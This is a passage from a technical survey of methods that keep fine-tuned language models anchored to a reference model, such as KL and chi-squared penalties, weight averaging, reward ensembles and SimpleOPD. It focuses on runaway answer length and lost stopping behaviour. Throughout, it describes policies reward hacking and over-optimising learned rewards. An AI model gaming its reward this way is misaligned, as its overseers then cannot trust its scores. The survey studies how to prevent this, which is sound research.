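where γ sets the weight of the new term. The extra text largely restored the policies' scores on public benchmarks and cost little reward. Raising beta instead, even to 100 times its usual value, did not fully restore them and cost much more. A KL penalty covers only the answers that the policy writes to its training prompts, so it does little for abilities that those answers never use.

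Mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning probably does little to preserve when the model stops. A 1,000-token document contains one end-of-text token, and the end of an article or web page looks quite different from the end of an assistant's reply. If the assistant ends its replies with a separate end-of-turn token, ordinary documents don't contain that token, so training on them can only make it less likely.

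A supervised loss on complete, good answers is more useful because each answer shows the policy where to stop. It also keeps working after the stopping probability has collapsed. The loss pushes the stopping logit up by 1 − p, where p is the policy's stopping probability at the end of the example. If p has fallen to 0.0001, the push is almost 1, or almost 0.2 with the weight that Meta used for Llama 3. In the earlier single-position example, a correctly computed KL penalty with a beta of 1 gave a push of only 0.0008 at that probability, because the penalty acts on stops that the policy samples, which are very rare by then.

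The push applies after text that resembles the examples, but a policy that has learned to write 3,000-token answers may seldom produce such text. The best evidence for the method comes from Stable-OPD, where adding complete solutions produced most of the gain in accuracy. That experiment did not show how much of the gain came from better stopping and how much from better mathematics.

### Averaging the weights

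Developers can also average each of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with the matching weight in another model. If both models started from the same copy, the result is usually a working model with behaviour somewhere between the two.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) averaged policies trained on a learned reward with the model they started from, to recover abilities lost in that training. As the reward rose, the policies got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, while their common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and lost abilities than nearly all the other methods compared, though it still gave up some of the reward. The conclusions were similar when the comparison included a KL penalty and experience replay, which mixes old training data into the new.

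Averaging the trained weights with the reference weights should partly reverse every change from training, including the change in stopping. Suppose the reference model stops at a natural ending with probability 0.8 and training has lowered this to 0.04. If the stopping logit changes linearly between the two sets of weights, a model halfway between them stops with probability 0.29, and one that keeps only 30% of the change stops with probability 0.50. Under a KL budget, by contrast, a policy can lose its stopping behaviour completely while staying close to the reference model elsewhere. But averaging also shrinks the useful changes, and in real networks the logit changes only roughly linearly.

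In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) combined three kinds of averaging. They trained two copies of Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model separately on a learned reward, merged them, and then moved the merged model back towards the starting point, keeping 30% of the change. They started another round from the result. As the model moved back, its KL fell almost in proportion but its reward fell more slowly, so a model that keeps 30% of the change keeps more than 30% of the gain in reward.

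In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral, another company's model, a slight preference counted for 0.5 points and a strong one for 1.5. A single run averaged 0.07. The merged model scored 0.13 after one round and 0.18 after three, and further rounds did not help. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the third-round model scored 66.8%, compared with 55.6% for Google's release of Gemma.

Ramé and colleagues also measured length, in one of the few direct tests of whether such methods control it. Answers grew longer as KL rose. Repeated averaging improved the trade-off between reward and KL, but it also made answers longer, so that third-round answers were longer than first-round answers at the same KL. To shorten them, the researchers subtracted 0.0005 points of reward per token in one run. Merging that policy with one trained without the penalty also reduced length, and gave more reward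 at a given KL than merging two policies trained the same way.

### Moving the reference model

The third kind of averaging in *WARP* replaces the frozen reference model in the KL penalty with a moving average of the policy's weights. After every training step, the average moves 1% of the way towards the current policy. With a frozen reference model, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for a beta of 0.1 and −0.46 for a beta of 0.01. With the moving average and a beta of 0.1, it went higher. With no penalty, the policy reached a KL of 200 within about 1,000 steps.

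*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) similarly updates the reference model in DPO and two related methods, which train on preferences without sampling. It reports that the updates reduce over-optimisation and that the trained models still perform well when far from the original reference.

A moving reference model gives much less protection than a fixed one against a slow loss of stopping. If it moves 1% of the way towards the policy at each step, it trails a steadily drifting policy by about 100 steps. If the stopping logit falls by 0.01 per step, then after 1,000 steps the odds of stopping are about 22,000 times lower than at the start, but only about 2.7 times lower than under the moving reference model. That gap stays the same as the drift continues, so the penalty for it doesn't grow. The penalty may slow the drift, but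 it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its original stopping behaviour.

Periodic resets bring back some of the original model. At fixed intervals, the program replaces the policy with its moving average, then restarts the average from the initial model. With a 1% update and a reset every 100 steps, about 37% of each new average comes from the initial model. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, policies recovered their reward quickly after each reset and drifted less overall. A reset should also restore some of the lost stopping probability, but the reward doesn't change, so if it favours length, it will immediately start lowering that probability again.

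### A heavier penalty on improbable answers

While KL averages the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, the chi-squared divergence, written χ², averages the ratio itself:

χ² = average of (π(y|x) / ref(y|x)) − 1.

If a policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in 22,000 times, its KL is 10 nats and its χ² is about 22,000.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a χ² penalty from an assumption about the learned reward. They assume that on the reference model's own behaviour, the learned reward has a positive correlation r with true quality. They call a policy's training reward hacking if its true quality ends up below the reference model's. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the reference model, they prove that

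gain in true quality ≥ (gain in learned reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

If the right-hand side is above zero, the policy has really improved. This suggests maximising the learned reward minus λ · √χ², where λ is the learned reward's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A less reliable reward therefore gets a heavier penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework. The penalty is hard to set in practice because developers rarely know r.

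Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median score from the large reward model over five runs, at the best penalty weight for each method.

| Training | True score | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reference model) | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
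| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

The KL and χ² penalties both prevented the large fall. Their scores differed by 0.13, which is less than the spread among the KL runs, so the evidence that χ² gives more consistent results is stronger than the evidence that it gives higher scores.

The penalty's effect on stopping depends on whether it applies to single tokens or whole answers. If the reference model stops with probability 0.20 at some position, a policy that never stops there has a KL of 0.22 nats and a χ² of 0.25, so a token-level χ² penalty is hardly any stricter than a KL penalty. But over a whole answer the probability ratios multiply, so very long answers incur a large χ² penalty. The next table uses the constant-hazard model from earlier to show the smallest divergence at which a policy can reach each mean length.

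| Mean length, compared with the reference model | Smallest KL (nats) | Smallest √χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 2 times | 0.31 | 1 |
| 5 times | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 6.7 | 77 |

If m is the multiple, the smallest χ² is (m − 1)² for m up to 2 and 2 · exp(m − 2) − 1 for larger m. A whole-answer χ² penalty would therefore allow moderate growth but heavily penalise a tenfold increase. It should also stop a policy from adopting a rare loop. If the reference model enters the loop once in a million answers, as in the earlier example, a policy that always loops has a √χ² of at least 1,000, compared with a KL of about 14 nats for a short loop.

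Penalising overall behaviour also worked better in another of their environments, a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes where small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Training with a KL penalty on individual actions gave a true score of −73,400, and a χ² penalty on them gave −74,800, both slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. A χ² penalty on how often the policy reached each combination of state and action gave −47,600. Stopping is similar, because a small change at each position can greatly change the whole answer.

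### Staying where the reward model is reliable

A policy's distance from the reference model does not reliably indicate how accurately the reward model will score its answers. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, therefore restrict the policy to text like the reward model's training data.

Dai and colleagues train a reward model that outputs the usual score and also predicts the next token in the preference data. If the policy writes a token whose predicted probability is below a small threshold, the token counts as unsupported. PPO's value function then learns a fixed, very low value for the text after that token, so training makes the token less likely. The values of supported tokens stay the same, provided the policy no longer writes unsupported ones. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of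 the method keeps improving the policy until it is the best one under the learned reward that uses only supported tokens.

They tested the idea with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between answers with only supported tokens, but agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance, when answers had unsupported tokens. This is direct evidence for the extrapolation problem described earlier. During ordinary training, unsupported tokens became much more common as the gold score fell. With the new method they stayed rare, and the gold score kept rising for all three proxies, even at KL values where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to get worse.

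One alternative method capped the learned reward near the level where over-optimisation had begun in earlier runs. The learned reward stayed near the cap but the gold score kept changing, so a steady reward doesn't prove that a policy has stopped drifting.

The restriction should discourage a policy from continuing into text unlike anything in the preference data. It seems less able to prevent long answers made of ordinary text, because it checks tokens one at a time. Suppose the probability of continuing, estimated from the data, is 10% at each of ten natural endings, and the threshold is 0.1%. Each continuation is supported, even though the probability of continuing past all ten endings is one in ten billion. Loops could also pass the test, since a language model usually gives the next repetition a high probability. And if people favoured longer answers when choosing between responses in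 the data, the long answers they preferred are all supported, so the restriction leaves the reward model's bias towards them in place. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust them less where they disagree. Dai and colleagues tested two versions, each with four reward models. One uses the lowest of the four scores, and the other uses their mean minus a multiple of their variance.

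An invented example shows what these rules catch. The last column subtracts the variance once.

| Answer | Four scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 200 tokens | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| The same answer with padding | 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7 | 1.55 | 1.4 | 1.54 |
| Endless repetition | 3.0, −1.0, 0.5, 2.5 | 1.25 | −1.0 | −1.31 |

The plain mean ranks endless repetition above the good answer. Both ensemble rules correct this, because the reward models score such strange text differently. But neither corrects the bias towards padding, which all four models share. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to learn the same length bias, so an ensemble should help with stopping mainly when answers become strange.

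In Dai and colleagues' experiments, most of the rival methods still over-optimised. They explain that ensembles are weak because all the reward models may overestimate the quality of the same unfamiliar answers. Using the lowest score in the ensemble can also under-reward good answers, because a single model that scores them too low determines the reward.

Running four reward models takes a lot of computation. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the weights of several reward models into one. This takes less, but a single model gives no measure of disagreement, and averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025) trains a policy to match a family of reward models without reinforcement learning, and reports that the policy performs better than one trained with ordinary DPO when the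 preference data are unrepresentative.

### SimpleOPD: masking the endings and anchoring the student

The clearest test of an anchor's effect on stopping comes from distillation. He et al. developed *SimpleOPD* in August 2026 to pass on mathematical proof-writing from SU-01, a teacher that can reason for over 100,000 tokens, to students whose answers were limited to 32,000 tokens in most runs. Training on the teacher's probabilities made the students less likely to end where they normally would, and answers grew until many reached the limit. Training clipped each update, as PPO does, but *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that clipping limits the size of a step without changing what the teacher's signal rewards.

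The first remedy was to ignore the teacher's signal on two tokens: the marker that closes the reasoning and the token that ends the answer. This helped for a while, but the truncation rate still rose sharply late in training.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the student stops at some position with probability 0.8 and the teacher with probability 0.1, and they agree on everything else. Stopping gives the student a reward of ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.08, and continuing gives it ln(0.9/0.2), or +1.50. Together they lower the stopping logit by 0.57 on average. Masking removes the −2.08, but the other tokens at that position are still rewarded, which lowers the logit by 0.24 on average. The student therefore still becomes less likely to stop, but more slowly.

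The second remedy, a KL penalty towards the student's starting point with a weight of 0.5, reduced truncation to nearly zero on its own. In the example, the best compromise between the teacher and the starting point at that position is to stop with probability 0.27, well above the teacher's 0.1. A weight of 1 would raise the compromise to 0.40.

The table gives scores for one student, Intern-S2-Preview. ProofBench tests written proofs, and the other two tests check final answers.

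| Training | ProofBench | AnswerBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| Distillation with masking | 38.1 | 77.6 | 95.0 |
| Distillation with the KL penalty | 38.5 | 79.1 | 95.8 |
| Distillation with both | 44.5 | 80.1 | 95.0 |

Masking alone scored almost as well as the KL penalty alone, even though it left the student with a serious truncation problem. He and colleagues picked each run's highest-scoring checkpoint, which may have hidden much of the deterioration late in training. The truncation curves are therefore better evidence about stopping than the table.

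This success doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a KL penalty can fail to prevent stopping from collapsing. The students could already end an answer, so their starting point was a good reference. The penalty was also heavy compared with those in most reward training, and the teacher's signal is a difference of log-probabilities, which puts it on the same scale as the penalty. A learned reward has no fixed scale, so it can outweigh a penalty with the same beta many times over.

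### What a tight anchor costs

The next table compares the methods by whether they protect the stopping decision itself. Experiments support the entries for averaging and *SimpleOPD*, and the other entries are inferences. The averaging entry rests partly on the length measurements in *WARP*.

| Method | Does it hold the stopping decision? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Hardly | More data and computation |
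| Supervised loss on complete answers | Yes, after text like the examples | Pulls answers towards the examples' length and quality |
| Averaging with the starting model | Partly, but length can grow again over repeated rounds | Gives up some reward |
| Moving reference model | No, if the drift is slow | Loses track of the original behaviour |
| χ² penalty on whole answers | Yes, against very long answers | Blocks rare good answers too |
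| Restriction to supported tokens | Only against unfamiliar text | Confines the policy to what the preference data cover |
| Reward ensemble | Only where the models disagree | Several reward models to train and run |
| Masking with a KL penalty (*SimpleOPD*) | Yes, if the student already stops well | Limits what the student learns from the teacher |

A penalty based on probability discourages rare answers whether they are good or bad. If the reference model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that always solves it has a KL of 9.2 nats and a √χ² of 100. A √χ² penalty could easily prevent the improvement that training was meant to produce.

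*SimpleOPD* gives some evidence that a strong penalty can limit learning. With GLM-4.7-Flash as the student, ProofBench scores rose from 30.8 before training to 37.2, 39.7 and 38.0 with penalty weights of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2. The paper concludes that the heaviest penalty limited learning, though the differences are small and the range of weights is narrow. Extra length was also partly useful, since raising the limit during distillation from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens increased Intern-S2-Preview's ProofBench score from 38.8 to 44.5. An anchor that kept answers at their original length might therefore have lost some of the gain.

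An anchor also preserves the reference model's faults. If the two models in the distillation example are swapped, the student starts out stopping with probability 0.1 and the teacher stops with probability 0.8. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.5 then puts the student's optimal stopping probability at 0.55, and a weight of 1 puts it at 0.40. The penalty, which preserved good stopping behaviour in the original example, now keeps the student from learning to stop as often as the teacher. Masking makes this worse, because it removes the teacher's direct training signal to stop.
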